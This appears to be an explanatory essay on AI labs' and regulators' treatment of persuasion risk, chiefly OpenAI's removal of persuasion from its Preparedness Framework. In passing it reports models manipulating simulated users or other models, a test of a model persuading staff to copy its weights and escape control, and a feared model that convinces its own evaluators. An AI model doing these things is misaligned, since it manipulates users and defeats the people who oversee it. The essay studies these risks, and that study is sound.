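# Is AI Persuasion a Catastrophic Risk or an Ordinary Harm?

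## What the dispute is about and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do through communication. Most of the concern is about large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can argue a case with one person for as long as that person keeps replying. Companies test their most capable models before releasing them, and if a model scores high enough on any of a few dangerous abilities, the company must hold it back until it has built protections. The dispute is about whether finding that a new model changes people's minds far more effectively than the previous one should be able to delay its release, or should only affect the rules on what customers may do with it.

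OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, listed persuasion as a catastrophic risk until April 2025. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage restrictions, instead of as "a core risk category". The choice matters in practice because rules for catastrophic risks and rules for ordinary harms apply at different times and to different things.

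### Release rules and usage rules

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and for responding to any it finds. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, twelve companies had one by December 2025, and nine of them had set conditions for halting a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical example.

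OpenAI starts from a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It counts harm as "severe" only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In one threat model for biological weapons, an AI model helps a novice with basic technical training make a known pathogen that they could not have made with the tools of 2021. The ability to give that help is also the capability threshold, the level at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards. Before release, staff run automated tests that approximate the capability, using a version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide what it can do. If the results need checking, staff can bring in outside experts or commission laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold,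 and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development as well.

OpenAI calls a capability that goes through this routine a tracked category. To qualify, a capability must meet five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to harm, a test that closely tracks the potential for that harm, and an outcome that counts as severe. The outcome must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with older tools. Finally, people must either feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

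Reaching a threshold can delay a model's development and release, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. By then, the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It released Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). An equally large jump in persuasive ability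 would not have triggered this procedure, because OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in the framework.

Usage policies govern what customers do with a model after its release. OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid customers to use its services to manipulate or deceive people, or for political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and warns that offenders may face account restrictions. These policies leave the model's persuasive ability intact, so their effect depends on the company noticing misuse and acting on it.

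OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk. But OpenAI argues in it that many such risks, including influence operations, are better handled by monitoring after release than by testing models beforehand. This is partly right, because an influence operation consists of many accounts, messages and audiences, and an evaluator who looks at a model's answers in isolation sees none of them. But monitoring begins only once people are already using the model, and a company can monitor only what passes through its own services.

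### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is often harmless or welcome, which is part of the difficulty. People pay teachers, doctors and coaches to persuade them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence on beliefs or actions that a person can, at least in theory, resist. The term covers rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. A fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise is persuading a client rationally, but one who shames the client about their body is manipulating them, even if every word is true. The paper treats deception as the special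 case of manipulation in which the manipulator instils a false belief.

As the example suggests, one conversation can contain both. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Manipulation does process harm whatever the outcome, because it bypasses a person's reasoning. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but its outcome can still be harmful. For example, sound advice about a healthier diet may lead someone into an eating disorder.

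This distinction makes it hard to set a persuasion threshold. The obvious measure is how much a model persuades people, but a model can score higher either by becoming better informed or by becoming better at lying. A company that withheld a model because of its score alone might be withholding it for arguing well. Counting only manipulation would avoid this problem, but evaluators would then have to decide which techniques were unfair in each conversation.

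Writers also disagree about what "persuasion" means. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, uses it much more broadly, to include deception, capturing attention, building relationships and even discovering new ideologies. Two people can disagree about how dangerous AI persuasion is simply because they have different activities in mind.

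### Three different worries

The most familiar worry is misuse, in which people use AI to sway other people. A government might run thousands of fake commentators before a foreign election, or a fraudster might automate the sustained flattery that a romance scam requires. In such cases someone intends the manipulation, and often works through a customer account that a company can close. Usage policies suit this worry reasonably well, provided that the culprit depends on the company's service and the company catches the abuse in time.

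A different worry is that an AI system might become persuasive enough to overpower human judgement. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a threshold for content able to "convince almost anyone to take action". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, where he argues against removing the persuasion category. Linch's rough scale of persuasive ability runs from the median person, through the median professional and the best human persuaders, to "genuinely superhuman persuasion", which is the level this worry concerns. Linch puts present systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional. If a system at the top level were possible, closing accounts afterwards would be a poor remedy, since the people it had persuaded might include those responsible for closing them. A test before release makes most sense for this case.

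Value drift is a slow change in what a population believes or cares about, caused by many small influences that no one has to intend. El-Sayed and colleagues describe something similar in a single user, warning that long interactions allow persuasion in "small and sometimes unnoticeable increments". If millions of people use chatbots that have the same slant, these increments could add up to a change in a society's outlook.

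A model can try to persuade people without being asked to. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, trained a small language model on persuasive arguments about harmless topics, after removing the deceptive ones. They then gave it simulated users who doubted various claims, without telling it to persuade them. The model argued for conspiracy claims in 59% of cases, up from 23% before the training. Because the users were simulated, the experiment measured attempts at persuasion, not whether anyone's beliefs would change. Still, the result makes it plausible that a developer who trains a model to sell shoes could end up with one that also argues for other things. Neither type of rule fits value drift well, because there may be no customer breaking a rule and no single model release that marks when the harm began.

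### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the direct evidence comes from randomised experiments that follow a common pattern. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers randomly assigned each participant a political issue and measured their attitude towards it with three questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then either talked with a language model or read a fixed message that a model had written. Immediately afterwards, they answered the same questions again.

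Participants in a persuasion study may change their answers for reasons other than the persuasion, such as the questions making them think, the day's news, or having just spent ten minutes with a chatbot. To separate out these effects, researchers need a control group that goes through the same procedure without the persuasion. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots influence users' views, the control group was a quarter of the participants, who chatted with the model about travel. They needed to talk to a chatbot too because half of the study's topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, and any conversation with one might change someone's views on those topics.

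Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 adults and ask how strongly they support free bus travel, on a scale from 0 (total opposition) to 100 (total support). They randomly assign 1,000 to talk with a chatbot that argues for free buses and the other 1,000 to talk with one that discusses recipes. Six months later, they ask everyone again.

| Average support for free buses | Before | Right after | Six months later |
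|---|---|---|---|
| Group that heard the case for free buses | 42 | 54 | 49 |
| Control group that discussed recipes | 42 | 44 | 45 |

The persuasive effect is the difference that the persuasion made to average attitude, compared with the control group. Since the groups may not start at exactly the same level, researchers can subtract one group's change from the other's:

effect right after = (54 − 42) − (44 − 42) = 12 − 2 = 10 points

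effect after six months = (49 − 42) − (45 − 42) = 7 − 3 = 4 points

Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains at follow-up, here 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. Without the control group, the researchers would have divided 7 by 12 and reported 58%, crediting the chatbot with a change that would have happened without it.

In real follow-ups, some participants never come back. If those who return were easier or harder to persuade than the rest, comparing everyone at the start with only the returners at the end will mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, dealt with this by calculating both effects from the same re-surveyed conversations. The effect in those conversations had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. About 15% of it remained, compared with almost three times that share in the bus example.

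### Why attitude points are not votes

Simon illustrates a ten-point effect with someone mildly opposed to beer who becomes lukewarm about it after talking to a barman, but still orders white wine. A voter whose support for free buses moves from 20 to 30 still opposes them, while one who moves from 45 to 55 has changed sides. An average of ten points could also mean that everyone moved by ten, or that a tenth of the participants moved by a hundred and the rest did not move. A campaign therefore cannot work out from the average alone how many votes it would gain.

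Agreeing with something is also easier than acting on it, so some researchers now measure behaviour directly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers instructed a model to get participants to sign a petition, and recorded signatures and donations as well as attitudes. Control conversations covered subjects such as recycling and antibiotics. Signing a petition is closer to voting than rating an opinion on a scale is, but participants can sign immediately, while the argument is fresh in their minds, and an election may be months away.

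Reach is the number of people who receive a persuasive message and attend to it. Experimenters pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to win the attention of people who would rather be doing something else. Simon considers this harder than persuading them. Suppose a referendum on free buses has a million voters, and the campaign in favor gets 20,000 of them to talk to its chatbot. If one in ten then decides to vote differently, that makes 2,000 votes. If 40% of those changes last until polling day, 800 remain, or 0.08% of the electorate. That would decide only a very close referendum, and the calculation leaves out any chatbot the opponents might use.

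Linch, too, gives more weight to the modest visible effects of AI persuasion in the world than to the laboratory results, though with moderate uncertainty. But the difficulty of getting attention weakens some of the three worries more than others. It is a much better reason to doubt a sudden campaign than to doubt value drift, because a propagandist has to find an audience, whereas the makers of an assistant that people consult every day already have one.

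## OpenAI's inclusion and removal of persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act on their own, and persuasion. The version that replaced it in April 2025 leaves persuasion out. In between, OpenAI tested several models for persuasive ability, and none of the scores it published was high enough to delay a release. The debate over dropping the persuasion rule is mostly about what the rule was for.

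### The four levels of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines persuasive ability as the quality of human persuasion that a model can supply at low cost. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes so much human effort, such as talking to voters one at a time or polishing a podcast. A model could produce persuasion up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. On this definition, a model that matched a very good human persuader at almost no cost would be dangerous, even if some humans were still more persuasive.

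The framework sorted models into four levels:

| Level | What the model's content can do | OpenAI's rationale | What the rules required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact, so a cheap supply of them changes little | Release allowed |
| Medium | Persuade as well as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Comparable to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce; a significant aid to biased journalism, voter turnout campaigns and typical scams | Release allowed |
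| High | Persuade as well as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A superhuman threat, useful for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | No further development until safeguards bring the risk down to High |

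From the start, OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a Medium model, even though it expected such a model to help with ordinary misuse such as propaganda and fraud. Only the High level could stop a release, and it was set far above Medium. Most people who persuade others for a living, such as salespeople, barristers and campaign strategists, are better at it than a randomly chosen person but far from able to change a country. The framework did not say which level a model with their ability would fall under, and it did not define "change agent". OpenAI acknowledged that its thresholds from Medium upwards were speculative.

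Staff were to run the tests twice, first on a version of the model without safeguards that they had also trained specifically for the misuse in question, and then on a version with safeguards. The second score decided whether OpenAI could release the model. OpenAI illustrated this with an imaginary model that scores High on persuasion. The Safety Advisory Group accepts the score, and the release stops. The company tightens its security, probably against foreign disinformation groups that might steal the model. Staff add safeguards until the score falls to Medium, an outside auditor confirms the result, and the release goes ahead. OpenAI could have picked any of its four categories for the example, so in 2023 it evidently saw nothing odd about delaying a launch because a model was too persuasive.

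The category also included deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. A sample scorecard listed tests that OpenAI might run, with the results left blank. Some measured opinions, for instance after long conversations with a digital "friend". Others measured actions, such as giving to charity or installing a browser extension. A few had nothing to do with politics. In one, the model would submit subtly dangerous research proposals to a biology laboratory to see whether staff approved them. In another, it would try to convince OpenAI employees to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new location, which might help it escape the company's control.

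Persuasion never clearly met the definition of catastrophic risk that was supposed to justify its place in the framework. The framework defined such a risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severe harm or death to many people. But in its rationales for the upper persuasion levels, OpenAI mentioned only elections, democracy, secrets and the control of states, not money or deaths. It may have thought the connection too obvious to spell out, since whoever controls a government can start a war.

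### How OpenAI's models scored

The first detailed results came with GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its safety report for the model, describes separate persuasion tests for text and speech. In the text tests, staff measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations changed people's opinions on political topics, and compared the results with those of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons. This result put the model just above the threshold for Medium, which OpenAI had set in advance.

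The voice test involved more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close, presumably so that the experiment could not affect a real contest. Participants listened to an audio clip or held a spoken conversation, and researchers measured how much their party preferences shifted in a hypothetical choice. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of human-recorded clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the effect was close to zero, at 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips. OpenAI rated the voice version Low.

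GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, scored Low in every category except persuasion, where it scored Medium. Because the framework gave each model the rating of its most dangerous ability, GPT-4o was rated Medium risk overall.

By early 2025 OpenAI was using a different set of tests. Its *o3 mini system card*, which covers a small model trained to reason at length before it answers, lists four. One compared the model's short political texts with texts by people and by other OpenAI models. Another compared the model's replies with human replies to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The other two were simulated games. In MakeMePay, the model tried to manipulate GPT-4o into donating money, and in MakeMeSay it tried to trick GPT-4o into saying a particular word. Since the target in both games was another AI model,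 the results are weak evidence of how people would respond.

OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for persuasion. It found the model's written arguments about as persuasive as human writing on the same topics, but no better than those of top human writers. This suggests that staff had come to read the High level as "better than the best writers". That is much easier to test than "country-wide change agent", but it is a different standard. A superb essayist may have no national influence, and people who change countries usually have followers, money or an office as well as arguments.

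Kowatek's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, quotes the ChangeMyView finding that GPT-4o, o3-mini and the larger reasoning model o1 all fell "within the top 80–90th percentile of humans", meaning their replies were more persuasive than roughly 80–90% of human replies. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2022, had reached only the 38th percentile. OpenAI would have counted the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman, but only in comparison with people who argue on Reddit. A model could be more persuasive than 95% of them and still be unable to swing a national election, so the percentile gives little idea of how close any model was to High.

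OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, mentions that the company had also published findings under the framework for its web-browsing agent Operator, its research tool deep research, and GPT-4.5. OpenAI had released all of these, as well as o1, so under the 2023 rules none of them can have scored above Medium with its safeguards in place.

### What changed in April 2025

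The new framework removed the Low and Medium levels on the grounds that they had played no practical part in OpenAI's work. Every persuasion score discussed above had been Low or Medium. OpenAI kept the High and Critical levels for biological weapons and cyberattacks and could have done the same for persuasion, but it dropped the category entirely.

OpenAI explained the removal in a single paragraph. It wrote that the framework was for risks that met its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and mentioned its work on provenance, the labelling of digital content to show where it came from. It also noted that its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views. It said it would continue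 studying how its models persuade people and form relationships with them, and investigating misuse such as influence operations. Elsewhere in the document, it also cited its ban on political campaigning and lobbying.

Provenance labels may help someone who comes across a fake video, but they do nothing for someone arguing with ChatGPT, who already knows where the words come from. The point about monitoring is stronger, because OpenAI was already doing it. When it rated o3-mini Medium, OpenAI listed live monitoring and targeted investigations of influence operations, extremism and political activity among its safeguards. At the level its models had reached, the measures it relied on after April 2025 were much the same as before. The main loss was the test before release and the threshold that might one day have stopped a launch.

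OpenAI explained its other changes more fully. It made AI self-improvement a tracked category because it saw a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk", a description that includes three of the five criteria. It stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get. But it kept them as a research category, a new class for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. For each research category, OpenAI commits to working out how the harm could happen, improving the tests, and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group periodically reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework.

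OpenAI did not make persuasion a research category either. This is harder to explain than its removal from the tracked list, because research categories exist partly for abilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously. OpenAI must have thought either that persuasion could not contribute to severe harm or that its other work made a research category unnecessary, but it did not say which.

OpenAI's framework still covers persuasion as a means to some other catastrophe, but no longer as a possible catastrophe in itself. One research category, Long-range Autonomy, covers a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Its definition includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", so it still applies to a model that persuades an employee to reveal a password in order to break into a power company. Another research category,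 Undermining Safeguards, covers models that deceive the people overseeing them.

### Which criterion persuasion fails

OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It did not say which of these criteria persuasion fails, but persuasion can be assessed against each one.

Severity is the most likely reason for the removal, since OpenAI's explanation refers directly to its definition of severe harm. A stolen election does not meet that definition unless it leads to mass casualties or vast economic damage. A model able to convince almost anyone might conceivably cause either, but neither version of the framework contains a threat model showing how persuasion could lead to harm on that scale. Without one, it is also hard to show that the risk is plausible in OpenAI's sense.

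The risk from persuasion is also hard to measure, since ranking a model against Reddit users is a poor way to gauge its potential for severe harm. But if this were the main problem, the obvious choice would have been to make persuasion a research category.

The case for calling the risk net new is stronger than propaganda's long history suggests, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if the same kind of actor could not previously have brought it about at the same scale or cost. The 2023 definition of persuasive ability focused on cost. If a small extremist group could suddenly afford the equivalent of a national campaign, the result would probably count as new.

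Mowshowitz could find no technical explanation for the removal except that persuasion fails the remaining requirement, that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. People who have been talked into something usually take time to do any damage, and others can try to talk them out of it. Value drift would not be instantaneous either, but nobody knows whether a society could reverse it. Mowshowitz may be right about OpenAI's thinking, but a lack of severity fits the company's wording better.

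The answer determines what could lead OpenAI to reinstate persuasion. If the obstacle is that persuasion is hard to measure, better tests would solve that. If the obstacle is that people recover, evidence that persuasion lasts would count against OpenAI's decision. But if the harm is not severe enough, neither better tests nor such evidence would be enough, and someone would have to show how changing people's beliefs leads to deaths or economic damage on the required scale.

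### Objections and replies

The most serious objection concerns Critical, the top level of the old scale. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI can deal with Medium-level persuasion elsewhere, and that society has a role in responding to it. But he thinks OpenAI removed the category because it regards the harm as mundane and reversible, and he argues that harm at the Critical level would be neither. Society could not cope with a model that can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. People might never try to undo the damage, because the model would have persuaded them not to. It could even convince its evaluators that it was not Critical. He expects this problem to begin well below the Critical level.

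This seems right as a reading of the criteria. If a harm disables the people who would have to repair it, it is irremediable in practice, so a Critical model ought to meet the test that Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI applied. That leaves open whether anyone can build such a model, and nothing in the 2024 and 2025 scores suggests that OpenAI was close.

OpenAI's defenders can therefore say that it removed a category for a danger that did not yet exist. Critics can reply that a preparedness framework is supposed to deal with such dangers. Mowshowitz worries that the new approach will delay work on them until it is too late. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, raised a similar concern in comments to Fortune for its article on the change, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Bogen thought it would be troubling if companies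 lowered the priority of risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them.

The published scores only partly support that worry. Models improved greatly on the ChangeMyView test between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored in the same range. Persuasive ability may have levelled off, or it may only be that comparison with Reddit users was no longer enough to distinguish between good models. More results would have helped settle this, but the new framework no longer requires OpenAI to produce them.

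Another critic, Brookings Institution senior fellow Courtney Radsch, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous to individuals", such as children, people who know little about AI, or those living under authoritarian governments. Her concern is a good reason to protect such people, but a weaker reason to bring back the old category. The 2023 thresholds compared a model's effect with that of ordinary writing or of a national figure, so a chatbot that was dangerous to a lonely fourteen-year-old could have scored Medium and been released.

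Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Another possible reason is scheduling, though OpenAI did not mention that either. The new framework relies heavily on automated tests because the company was releasing models more often, and a persuasion study with thousands of participants and a follow-up a week later is hard to fit into such a schedule. Commercial pressure may therefore have played a part without anyone deciding that manipulation was acceptable.

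Shyam Krishna, the RAND Europe researcher who described OpenAI moving persuasion out of its core risk categories, was more cautious. He told Goldman and Kahn that it was not yet clear how the change would affect areas such as politics, where AI's persuasive abilities were "still a contested issue".

Some safety researchers agreed with OpenAI. One told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that it was reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk that a model will help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Both points are fair, but the difficulty of evaluating the risk is at least as good a reason to do more research, and terms of service suit only cases where a customer is doing something wrong.

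AI Lab Watch, a website that follows the safety practices of AI companies, also approved of the removal. Its post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure "more sensible" and found it clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. Under the old framework, OpenAI planned to add safeguards and then test whether the dangerous ability still showed up. The post points out that a model may refuse a plain request in a test but still comply when a user knows how to get around its safeguards. The new framework calls for evidence that the safeguards themselves work, but the post criticizes OpenAI for never saying how much evidence would be enough.

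The post separates two things that the old persuasion category had combined. Its author was "somewhat worried" about manipulation and deception, but less so about changing people's views, which OpenAI had concentrated on. OpenAI's most thorough experiments, on GPT-4o, did measure political opinions, while the o3-mini tests of manipulation and trickery used another AI model as the victim. If deceiving people is the more dangerous ability, OpenAI tested the less dangerous one more thoroughly. It could have responded by narrowing the category to manipulation. Google DeepMind did something similar five months later, when it added a category for harmful manipulation.

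Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, often appears among the critics, but he objected instead that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models that have had extra training for a particular purpose. He was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework. OpenAI does say that a fine-tuned version of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to think that it has become much more capable. This has some bearing on persuasion, because in the experiment by Chang and colleagues, a little extra training on harmless persuasive arguments made a model argue for conspiracy theories more often. A test of the original model would not have caught that change, even if OpenAI had kept the persuasion category.

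### Later versions

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, written for Californian and European law, brought the subject back in a weaker form. It uses a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. It also lists election interference and the manipulation of public opinion as examples of harmful manipulation, so political harm counts without a link to deaths or money. But it sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks and none for manipulation, so it does not specify how manipulative a model would have to be before OpenAI held it back. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other risks. When it announced the document, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of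 its approach to the most serious risks.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework again. The reasons were Astra's hacking ability and a test in which another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither reason involves persuasion, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026.

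OpenAI's delay in updating the framework weakens one possible defence of the 2025 decision, that the company can always put persuasion back if models become dangerous. OpenAI undertook to review the framework at least once a year, and in April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. Yet it was still using the April 2025 version when it announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that level. Without a test before release, OpenAI might also learn of a jump in persuasive ability only from outside researchers or from what happened to users.

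## How other companies and governments classify persuasion

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The European Union and two Chinese research organisations also treat manipulation as a severe risk. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has no such category, and the laws of California and New York would cover persuasion only in unusual cases. These bodies were judging much the same technology, and they disagree mainly about which harms are severe enough to include.

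### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets "critical capability levels", which resemble OpenAI's thresholds. Each level describes the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with people, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

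This definition is demanding, and a model that changes people's opinions but not their actions does not meet it. "Extra" harm means harm beyond what would happen without generative AI, so harm that a propagandist could do equally well with leaflets does not count. The influence also has to come through contact with the model itself. In a March 2026 post about its experiments with human participants, Google DeepMind (2026) described the level as covering "direct human-AI interactions". A network of fake accounts posting model-written comments would probably fall outside it.

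The framework gives no figure for "severe", whereas OpenAI measures severity in deaths and dollars. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is more specific about what the company means. Because the framework deals with what a model's capabilities could lead to, the company sets aside what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm and counts only harmful outcomes. These may be economic, physical, psychological or societal, and the report's example of a societal harm is "democratic degradation". An election corrupted by a manipulative model could therefore count even if nobody died. The company judges how much damage to a democracy would be severe.

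Google DeepMind calls the level "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and warns that the definition may change substantially. The level is not optional, though. The 2025 framework also had exploratory levels for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Google DeepMind explicitly exempted those levels from its rules on whether a model's risk is acceptable, but it did not exempt the manipulation level.

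If a model reaches the level, staff must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that their protections make the risk acceptably low. The company can keep developing the model but cannot release it until an internal governance body accepts that argument. However, in judging the risk, the company may consider what other publicly available models can do. If a competitor has already released an equally manipulative model with weaker protections, Google DeepMind can conclude that its own release would add little risk. If the leading models all become more persuasive at about the same time, the first company to release one would make it easier for the others to follow.

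The framework also recommends how well a company should protect a model from theft. For manipulation, Google DeepMind chose a moderate level of security because the harm would develop at a "lower velocity" and society could defend itself. Under OpenAI's criteria, slowness could be a reason not to track a risk at all, since the harm must be either instantaneous or irremediable. Google DeepMind's approach is better because slow harm leaves more time to respond to a stolen model but can still become very large.

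Version 3.1 of the framework kept the level's wording and the label "exploratory". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised the recommended security for all its misuse levels, adding defences against disloyal employees and well-funded groups outside government. It also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. According to the company's post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026), these should help it spot less extreme risks sooner. The company set such levels for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation.

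The lack of a lower level is odd, because such a level would naturally cover harms that are easier to imagine than a manipulation catastrophe, such as a wave of unusually effective fraud or interference that swings a regional election. The company has left open the option of adding one later.

### Testing Gemini for manipulation

Google DeepMind first published results under the new level in November 2025, for Gemini 3 Pro. The company measured how often the model tried to manipulate people and, separately, how well it succeeded.

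For the first measurement, staff had Gemini talk with another chatbot that played a user facing a decision. In one condition they simply asked Gemini to help, and in the other they told it to push a particular position and gave it manipulative techniques it could use. They also analysed conversations from the experiment with people. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in both conditions. The increase in the helpful condition is more troubling because nobody had asked for manipulation.

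The second measurement involved 610 people in the UK. Some talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while the others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Staff recorded changes in opinion and whether participants would sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause, then compared the odds of a change in the two groups. Both Gemini models beat the flashcards on most measures, but the newer model did not do significantly better than the older one. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation level and was not near the "alert threshold", an earlier warning point meant to leave time to prepare.

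The same model had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. The two kinds of test are not directly comparable, but at this point Google DeepMind had evidence of a jump in hacking ability and no evidence of one in manipulation.

A study of this size could easily have missed a modest improvement, though. It also did not clearly separate manipulation from persuasion in general, because the instructions allowed the chatbot to manipulate but did not require it. A participant it convinced with a good argument counted the same as one it misled. And a stranger's willingness to sign a petition after one conversation is very different from the high-stakes situations in the definition. The result is good evidence against a dramatic new ability to control people, but weaker evidence about what a determined group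 could do over months.

Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found that overtly harmful replies were uncommon. This tested the model's safeguards more than its persuasive ability, because a model can refuse to write extremist propaganda and still be very good at changing minds.

Google DeepMind was still running such tests a year later. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has a chapter on manipulation with threat models, an assessment against the critical level and outside testing. The assessment takes up about eleven pages, more than those for weapons and cyberattacks combined. But the report's tests of safeguards against misuse cover only weapons and cyberattacks.

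Like Google DeepMind, xAI puts manipulation in this group. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses manipulation alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and treats all three as "dual-use" capabilities, meaning they have both good and bad applications.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation in two ways. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban applies to particular products and uses, much as a company's usage policies do. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

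The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to explain how developers can meet the second set of duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The code defines manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition gives special weight to extended conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and it refers to damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights. It sets no minimum number of deaths or cost.

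Because the definition mentions decision-makers, a model that could talk one finance minister into a disastrous policy would meet it, even if it persuaded no one else. Most experiments measure average effects on members of the public, so they provide little evidence about this case.

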